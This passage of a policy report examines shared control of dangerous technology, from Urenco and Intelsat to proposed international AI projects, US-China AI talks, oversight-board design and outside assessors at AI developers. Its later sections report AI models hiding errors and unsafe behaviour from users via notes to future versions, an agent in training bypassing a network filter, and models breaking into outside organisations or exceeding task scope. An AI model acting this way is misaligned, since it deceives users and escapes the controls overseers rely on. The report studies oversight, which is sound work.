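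The senators' anger suggests that the veto had some value, since a president who wanted to use the bomb would have had to ask London or openly break the agreement. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington and was assured that he would be kept informed, but Britain no longer had a veto.

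A joint body can keep meeting after it has lost the power that made it matter. The committee outlasted the veto, and its American members were still meeting in July 1948, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948).

Britain had already begun preparing to work alone. State Department minutes show that in October 1945 its ambassador told the committee that Britain would set up a research establishment for all aspects of atomic energy. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States agreed to resume full cooperation on weapons in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build them itself.

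### Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany have had more success with a joint veto. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need a small increase, but the same machines can enrich uranium further to produce material for a bomb.

Urenco's managers run the business, while a Joint Committee of British, Dutch and German government representatives supervises its dangerous parts. The committee deals with matters such as safeguards against military use, the protection of secrets and the transfer of technology to other countries. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any of the three can block a proposal regardless of its stake in the company. The British and Dutch governments now own a third each, and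 two German energy companies share the rest.

All three countries had been developing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium, and none was far enough ahead to manage easily without the others. Sharing the cost could also end their dependence on the United States, which supplied most of the Western world's enriched uranium and stopped taking new orders in 1974. West Germany had a further reason to stay, because it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and joint control reassured its neighbours that it was keeping the promise.

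The veto mattered in the late 1970s, when the Dutch parliament objected to supplying Brazil without stronger guarantees about plutonium, a reactor by-product that can be used in bombs. The other two governments pressed for the sale. The Dutch eventually agreed, after their veto power had brought a delay and some additional conditions. Meanwhile, West Germany planned a Urenco plant on its own territory, which would weaken the veto by making production less dependent on the Dutch.

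The committee couldn't protect the technology from theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

Urenco is good evidence that governments can share a veto over a dangerous technology for more than fifty years, but weaker evidence that allies can restrain a leader, because no partner in Urenco was as far ahead of the others as the United States was in 1945.

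### Intelsat

Intelsat did have a dominant member. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each country's share of the costs and votes depended on how much international traffic it was expected to send. Comsat, the company representing the United States, began with 61%. Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5%.

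The founders meant these rules to be temporary, and the members replaced them in 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, and never below 50.6% | In line with use, up to 40% |
| Support needed for an important decision | The American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or every board member but three |
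| Could the United States decide alone? | No | No |
| Could it block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needed three other board members |

Under the first rules, an important decision needed 73.5% of the votes. Comsat could reach that with British and German support. But if the Western Europeans all refused, Comsat and the other three countries had only 69.5%, so the Europeans could restrain the leader if they stayed united.

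The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes because an international telephone network is of little use without other countries to call. It also wanted one worldwide system under American leadership before the Soviet Union could offer another. The partners needed American satellites and rockets. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they didn't use it commercially. This helped persuade Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane.

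Intelsat required members to consult it about possible economic harm before they set up a separate international satellite system. The United States, the leading member, shared its decisions for about twenty years. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that competing American satellites were in the national interest, which allowed American firms to compete with the joint system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

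Intelsat's history is relevant to AI because a leading country accepted rules under which its partners could outvote it, although the votes were about money and technology rather than preventing a catastrophe.

### Three ways of sharing AI development

One proposal is a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN's member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each. If the laboratory were the only place allowed to train the most capable models, the leading government would give up its lead, its exclusive control of the technology and most of its influence over decisions. It might agree if it feared losing control of its own systems, or expected to lose more than it gained from a race. A government that expects to win will probably refuse. It could more easily accept a laboratory that only does safety research, to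 which it would contribute some computing power and access to its models. But such a laboratory could not control what the leader releases.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. It treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together.

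Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives a more detailed plan. The author wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to guard against the leading country becoming a dictatorship, though he isn't confident in every detail. A small group of democracies would found it. Votes would be proportional to ownership, and the United States would have 52%. Countries would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. They would also divide control of the computers and of the model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

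With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that needed a simple majority. Its allies could block only decisions that needed a larger one. If those required two-thirds, for example, allies with just over a third of the votes could block them. Which decisions need a larger majority would therefore matter more to the allies than their exact shares. How the computers are divided among the countries might matter even more, since a country that houses essential machines can switch them off.

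The United States would give up exclusive control of the most powerful models and part of the profits. In return, it would share the costs with its allies, get them to stop competing, and keep the largest vote. Its companies might be harder to persuade. Anthropic's shareholders, for instance, would expect a lot of money if a treaty banned the company from training new models independently.

A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also warns that a project with many members may be unable to stop the technology from spreading, which might be reason enough to reject it. Khan's theft makes this a serious worry, and strict security can reduce the risk but not remove it. A purely American project could leak too, but it would probably give fewer people in fewer places the chance to steal the technology.

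A less ambitious plan would leave development to companies and encourage people around the world to buy their shares. The leader would give up very little. But foreign shareholders, like the investor with a 27% stake in the earlier example, would have no more reason for caution than the developer.

The remaining proposal is to trade access to chips for safety rules. A country that inspected its data centres and enforced agreed safety standards would get a reliable supply of advanced chips. The United States would give up some of its freedom to cut off that supply. It might agree because the rules would apply in places careless developers could otherwise move to, and because its chipmakers would gain dependable customers.

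New American export rules from November 2026 require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. They don't make any American developer safer, and the countries on the list had no vote on them. A trade in chips would restrain the leading country only if its own companies had to obey the same safety rules and its allies could withhold something when those companies broke them.

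### Does the leader need its allies?

The obvious objection to all these plans is that a country far enough ahead can refuse them. The United States dropped Britain as a partner when it no longer needed British scientists, and a country whose AI systems did most of its research would need foreign scientists even less.

The United States can't yet build its most advanced AI computers alone. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI computers use. Countries with cheap energy can host data centres. Foreign hospitals and governments have useful data, but this is a weaker bargaining tool because developers already have an enormous amount of text and can pay people to produce more. Allied governments can also refuse to let a model into their markets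 or their armed forces.

These are real needs, but withholding supplies would take time to have an effect. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines tomorrow, existing data centres would keep running, and a company could still release a dangerous model that week. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts and US allies rely on American military protection. So far, Dutch export restrictions on these machines have mainly targeted China, and the Netherlands adopted them under American pressure. Control of the supply chain is therefore more useful for negotiating a lasting agreement than for blocking a particular release.

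The leader can also reduce its dependence on allies. In November President Donald Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he imposes them, American developers will rely less on foreign energy and keep fewer computers where an ally could switch them off.

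On balance, the allies have enough to bargain with if they act together and soon. No single ally controls everything the United States needs, and Britain's experience between 1941 and 1943 shows how quickly a partner's contribution can lose its value. But American negotiators would reasonably ask what China would do during any delay the allies imposed. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A smaller lead could push the United States to take more risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. The United States would find an allied veto much easier to accept if China were also holding back.

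### The dialogue with China

The United States and China, which are rivals rather than allies, have begun to talk about AI. Officials held a first discussion during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

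The announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what information the governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still described the channel as one the countries were establishing. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

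Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for one government to warn the other. He added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Without such reporting, a government might not learn of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in in time to warn anybody.

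Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major operations on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

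Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Earlier that week, he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

None of this yet creates shared decision-making. Neither China nor the United States can delay the other's models, and no joint body votes on anything. Even if both sides keep the military agreement, it only commits each government to control its own forces.

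A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, a prompt call might persuade China that it was an accident. The channel would be much less useful for enforcing a slowdown, because a country secretly breaking the agreement would have no reason to report itself. To catch a breach in time, each country would need inspectors or another independent way to see what its rival was training.

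Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they want their guardrails to restrain either country, they will have to decide who can inspect data centres and what happens if inspectors find a forbidden training run.

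## Which design features decide whether a board can restrain a developer?

A joint board needs inspectors and penalties, and its founders must also settle procedural matters, such as how many members have to attend a vote. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses these choices for AI companies. Its advice is meant for boards that one company sets up to watch its own conduct, so some of it needs adapting for a board that several parties share.

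Schuett and colleagues think no single design suits every company, but they warn that apparent formalities can change what a board does. If nearly every member must attend a vote, a few absences can leave the board unable to decide. The developer then can't release a model if it needs the board's approval, but it can if the board has to vote to stop the release.

### Training, internal use or release

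The decision to release a model is the obvious one to share with a joint board. Schuett and colleagues call release a decisive moment, because the company can still find and fix a fault before outsiders use the model. Release is also easy to recognise, and reviewers have a finished model to test.

By then, though, the company's own staff may have used the model for months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A board that saw only the results of the old tests might well have approved the model.

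Problems can begin even earlier, during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun at that stage to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

A board that reviews a training run beforehand can judge only the plan, because the model doesn't exist yet. A developer also runs many small experiments, and having to submit them all would swamp the reviewers and give the developer a good reason to leave the arrangement. It seems sensible to review only the largest runs before they start, and then review each new model before staff use it widely or let it act without supervision.

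OpenAI's governance framework covers models the company has released, but it applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. Boundaries like this can lead to disputes over definitions, because a developer can call a public launch a preview or heavy internal use a test.

### Advice or a veto

Companies agree more readily to a board that only advises. Nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Resigning embarrasses a company, but members can do it only once, and they then have no say in the next product.

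Schuett and colleagues explain that a company can make an outside board's decisions binding by signing a contract with it. A board of the company's own employees can rarely have that power. Even a binding decision doesn't physically prevent a release, and the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is having to pay for it. The contract might also let the company's directors overrule the board if they vote against it by the same majority. Schuett and colleagues expect binding boards to work better and many companies to refuse them for that reason.

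### Three reviewers and a dangerous model

The voting rule determines how often a board blocks dangerous models and how often it blocks safe ones by mistake. Suppose three reviewers examine each model before release. Each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

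Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can block a release, a dangerous model gets out only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a safe model gets out only when nobody objects, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the reviewers block 27.1% of safe models.

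Under majority rule, two of the three reviewers must object to stop a release. All three miss a dangerous model 0.8% of the time and exactly two miss it 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the board approves 10.4% of dangerous models. It stops only 2.8% of safe ones.

These figures depend heavily on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same flawed report from the developer, they will miss the same dangers, and 20% of dangerous models will pass review under any voting rule. The table also gives a middle case, in which half of each reviewer's misses come from shared evidence. In that case, all three reviewers miss the danger in one out of ten dangerous models because of the developer's report, and their remaining misses are independent.

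| Objections needed to stop a release | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released: independent errors | Half the misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Two | 2.8% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

If board members share half of their failures to spot dangerous models, a veto that any one member can use becomes about twelve times less reliable, yet it still blocks just as many safe models. Access to information therefore matters more than any other feature of a board.

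Reviewers can also become careless because they know others are checking. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. If each of the three reviewers missed 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, individual vetoes would let 6.4% through, eight times as many as before.

### The cost of stopping safe models

A safe model that the board delays might have helped a hospital or a team repairing faulty software. Whether individual vetoes are worth that loss depends on how many models are dangerous. If five in every hundred are, replacing majority rule with individual vetoes delays about 23 more safe models per hundred and catches an average of about 0.5 more dangerous ones, or about 48 safe models delayed for each extra dangerous one caught.

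In the earlier invented example, releasing a model three months early was worth $500 million to the developer and its partner. Delaying 48 safe models by three months each would cost the companies about $24 billion, so individual vetoes would be worth having if a dangerous release did more harm than that, as the $50 billion incident in the example did.

But if half of the reviewers' misses come from shared evidence, the board has to delay about 156 safe models to catch one more dangerous one. Those delays cost the companies $78 billion, more than the incident would. Whether the veto is worth using therefore depends on what the reviewers can see. These calculations leave out customers who wanted the model and put a price on lives, so they are better for comparing rules than for choosing one.

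A board could let any single reviewer hold a release for two weeks and require a majority to hold it for longer. This would limit the delay caused by a mistaken objection. But two reviewers who missed a danger could outvote the one who saw it, unless somebody uses the two weeks to find new evidence.

Giving one reviewer better evidence can make a large difference. Suppose that two reviewers still owe half their misses to shared evidence, while the third investigates independently but still misses 20% of dangers. If each reviewer has a veto, the share of dangerous models released falls from 10.1% to 2.2%. Under majority rule it is still 14.7%, because the two who rely on the developer's report can outvote the third. An independent investigator therefore needs either a veto or the right to show colleagues what she found.

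### Assessors inside the developers

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its models, records or staff. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework for such work from AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. The framework defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor.

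Anthropic has given the nonprofit METR the widest access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

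CNA reports that, during negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them.

SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Its task is to review one chapter of a risk report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider widening these rights after the review.

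OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes most of the terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of Transluce's own agreement. The assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reprinted by Head Topics.

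| Assessor | Scope | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's, for six people | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, data and staff, for six people over four months | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |
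| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Its own report, after redactions and without results on internal-only models |
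| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' inner workings to monitor and correct training | Internal models and systems, with few details public | Some findings, though it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's role looks the least like oversight. thezvi compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a board should probably not count it as an independent check.

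Assessors only inform decisions that other people make. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and can complain directly to the committee about problems with access. This arrangement is promising because a committee with the power to halt a release gets evidence that OpenAI's managers have not edited. The public will learn less than the committee does. If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the committee but cannot publish the result.

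### What OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. According to Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

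Apollo's terms are especially awkward for an employee with something to report. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who knows that OpenAI will hear of the conversation is unlikely to start one. thezvi quotes another rule that lets Apollo publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could protect whistleblowers by giving them a trusted contact.

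Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and approve the members of some teams. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also see the scheme as a retreat. One, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

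OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

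There are good reasons for some of the restrictions. A company has to screen visitors who will handle valuable secrets. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed with Apollo not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the limits affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". But Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, so the lack of an industry standard can't fully explain OpenAI's terms. The critics are right that the first phase falls short of the promise, though it is still more than outsiders had before. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

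The limits may already be affecting the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. A board that receives an inconclusive report needs to know whether the assessors searched fully and found nothing or were unable to search fully. If they were unable to, the board should refuse approval until they can.

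### Triggers that start a review

A board can meet on fixed dates, whenever the developer asks, or whenever a listed event occurs. Fixed dates suit routine business but not the review of a model due for release within days. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which can meet only at the company's request can't respond properly to emergencies. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, so the choice between them can affect whether it acts in time.

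Listed events might include the start of a training run above a certain size, a dangerous score on a test, or an agent's escape from its restrictions. The list has to be written before the results are known, like the stopping rule in a drug trial. Otherwise the developer can argue after a bad result that the test was never very important.

A trigger can also determine the outcome, for example by forbidding release until a named safeguard passes a test, which leaves less room for last-minute pressure. But nobody can list every danger in advance, as OpenAI learned when its long-running model failed in ways that its tests had missed. Board members therefore also need the right to open a review on suspicion alone.

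Hassabis also wanted test questions to be secret, which is possible without a developer giving up control of its model. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers describing an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect that guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity and in tests by government bodies.

### Choosing the members, and how a veto changes the choice

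Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted one week after the company announced it in 2019. Two of its eight members were so controversial that employees petitioned to remove them, and another member resigned in protest at how the company had set it up. Schuett and colleagues recommend a separate committee with enough time and expertise to choose the first members. The board would be more independent if it then filled its own vacancies, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

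Self-appointment suits a joint board less well, because each partner will want its own representative. The partners could each choose one member and require those members to agree on several outsiders. The members might take months to agree, so the founders should decide who votes in the outsiders' place until then. If the developer's managers hold those votes, they have a reason to prolong the search.

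Removal needs even stricter rules than appointment. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would not let a company remove members for decisions it disliked. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Long terms protect members who make unpopular decisions, but also make it harder to replace ineffective ones.

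OpenAI's internal arrangements have been less settled. In 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up a Safety Advisory Group of company staff. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's leader serves for one year, which OpenAI said balanced experience with fresh perspectives. The article also reports that two successive heads of the company's Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, left the post within a year without a public announcement. They may have moved for ordinary reasons, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the company had replaced someone for being too cautious.

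A veto also creates a problem by changing whom a company is willing to appoint. The company may give the power to stop releases to somebody friendlier than its present adviser, or less inclined to look for trouble. Suppose the present adviser notices 90% of dangerous models and persuades the managers to stop half of those, preventing 45% of dangerous releases. A more compliant person who has a veto but notices only 40% of dangerous models would prevent at most 40%.

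This is a strong objection to giving a veto to an employee whom the chief executive chooses. It is weaker for a joint board, because a partner or an outside body can appoint the person who holds the veto. A developer with several possible partners may still prefer the least curious one. The founders could reduce this danger by choosing the members before settling their exact powers. They could also keep a critical adviser alongside the new board, since one person can investigate a model while another decides whether to stop it.

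### Time, staff and money

None of the outside boards in the study by Schuett and colleagues seems to have required full-time work. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. That might be enough time for occasional advice on police equipment, but a member who has to decide whether an AI model could help make a weapon needs far more, or a staff that has it. The part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee have the same problem.

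The work can grow quickly, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and further invitations brought the total to six days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

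A board needs enough assessors to make use of its access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents and to leave some unread. Krell supports the arrangement as a pilot but wants the number of assessors to grow as the models become more capable.

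A trust could fund the board, as one does for Meta's Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year in 2023. Philanthropists could also pay, though they have their own opinions about AI. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot but relies on the company for computing power and equipment, so OpenAI could hamper its work by withholding either.

One outside body could serve several developers. Schuett and colleagues note that this would build expertise and spread the cost. It would also make the body less dependent on any single company, provided the developers trusted it not to share one developer's secrets with another.

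### Penalties the board will actually use

A contract can require the developer to pay a fine if it releases a model against the board's decision. In the invented example, the fine had to exceed $500 million if the chance of detection was 50%. The money could go to a fund for people harmed by AI systems, so that the partner could not waive the fine.

A very severe penalty may be impossible to sustain, as Altman's brief dismissal showed. The contract could instead start with a fine the developer can afford and double it for each repeated breach.

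Publicity and resignations can support these penalties, but their effect depends on how outsiders react. A lawsuit requires someone with the right to sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and about 80 other incidents in the same week that the company announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court might impose heavier penalties than any board could, but only long after the incidents.

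### What the public learns, and when

Developers have a fair case for some secrecy, because a description of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish. The contract should limit that time, because otherwise a company could postpone a report indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed.

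A board can publish its decisions without publishing its evidence. To show that it works, it would only need to list each model it delayed, the length of the delay and the general reason. The public would then not have to rely on testimony in a lawsuit, which is how it learned about the delays at OpenAI. If security prevents the board from naming a model, it could still report that it delayed one and name it once the danger has passed.

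Someone independent of the developer needs to judge its redactions, because readers can't tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly helps, as does Transluce's plan to report which of its requests OpenAI refused. An outsider with access to the full text, such as a judge or a public official, could settle the remaining disputes.

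### Who can close the board down

A company's management or directors can disband a board of employees at any time. An outside board with a contract is safer, but only until the parties agree to end it, as OpenAI and Microsoft apparently did with their AGI panel. The board's founders can require a third party's consent to dissolve it, insist on a long notice period, and keep its powers in force for any model already under review, so that nobody can escape an objection by dissolving the board.

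A company can also replace a board with a weaker one and claim that oversight continues. After the resignations at Axon, the company created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. The consent rule should therefore apply both to abolishing the board and to changing its remit, budget or access. A cut in access may be the hardest of these changes for outsiders to notice.

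### A checklist for a proposed board

Anyone judging a proposal can ask its founders to point to the clause that answers each of these questions:

- Does the developer need approval for its largest training runs and for internal use, or only for release?
- If the members are absent or divided, does the model wait or go out?
- Can the members start a review themselves, and which events start one automatically?
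- Which evidence can they collect without the developer's help, and may any employee talk to them in private?
- Who can remove a member, and for what reasons?
- How many full-time experts work for the board, and who could cut their pay?
- What does the developer lose if it ignores a decision, and who receives any fine?
- When will the public learn that the board has delayed a model?
- Whose consent do the parties need to weaken or abolish the board?

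## How do joint boards compare with company self-governance and with one government's regulation?

A developer that refuses to join a joint board still has its own safety rules and has to obey the law wherever it does business. A board is worth setting up only if it restrains the developer in ways that company policy and ordinary regulation don't.

### What developers promise

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies promised to publish a framework and later did so, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares those frameworks. Six others made the same promise but did not publish one.

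The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving lower scores for what a company said it "may" do than for what it said it will do. Two other researchers checked the scores.

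Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by adopting practices other companies already use.

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard for these marks and read only the companies' frameworks, so a careful company with a short policy does badly. A company can also score well for promises it breaks. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the test results it had promised to share. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

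The finding that three companies had a board-level risk committee is also weaker than it appears. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% on that criterion, but Anthropic, the third, scored only 25% because it had no designated committee at the time.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. No company scored above 50% for its promise to stop development if its safeguards proved inadequate. Under their safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic can both judge their safeguards against those of their competitors, which brings competitive pressure into the policies.

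The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Its February 2026 replacement dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained the change, while other companies have weakened their frameworks without saying why. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reports.

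### The pauses of 2026

What the companies did in 2026 was better than their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or a release at least four times:

- **OpenAI, August:** OpenAI found that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. On 18 August it also announced steps to slow its training, citing both Astra and the Hugging Face attack. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.
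- **Anthropic, August:** The company had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- **OpenAI, September:** An agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press connected the pause instead with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
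- **OpenAI, late September:** OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. ITPro reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

The managers who ordered each pause could also have ended it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have made the company delay a release for longer, but there is no public sign that it ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without needing any partner or government to agree, although it hadn't yet updated its framework with the safeguards such a capable model needed.

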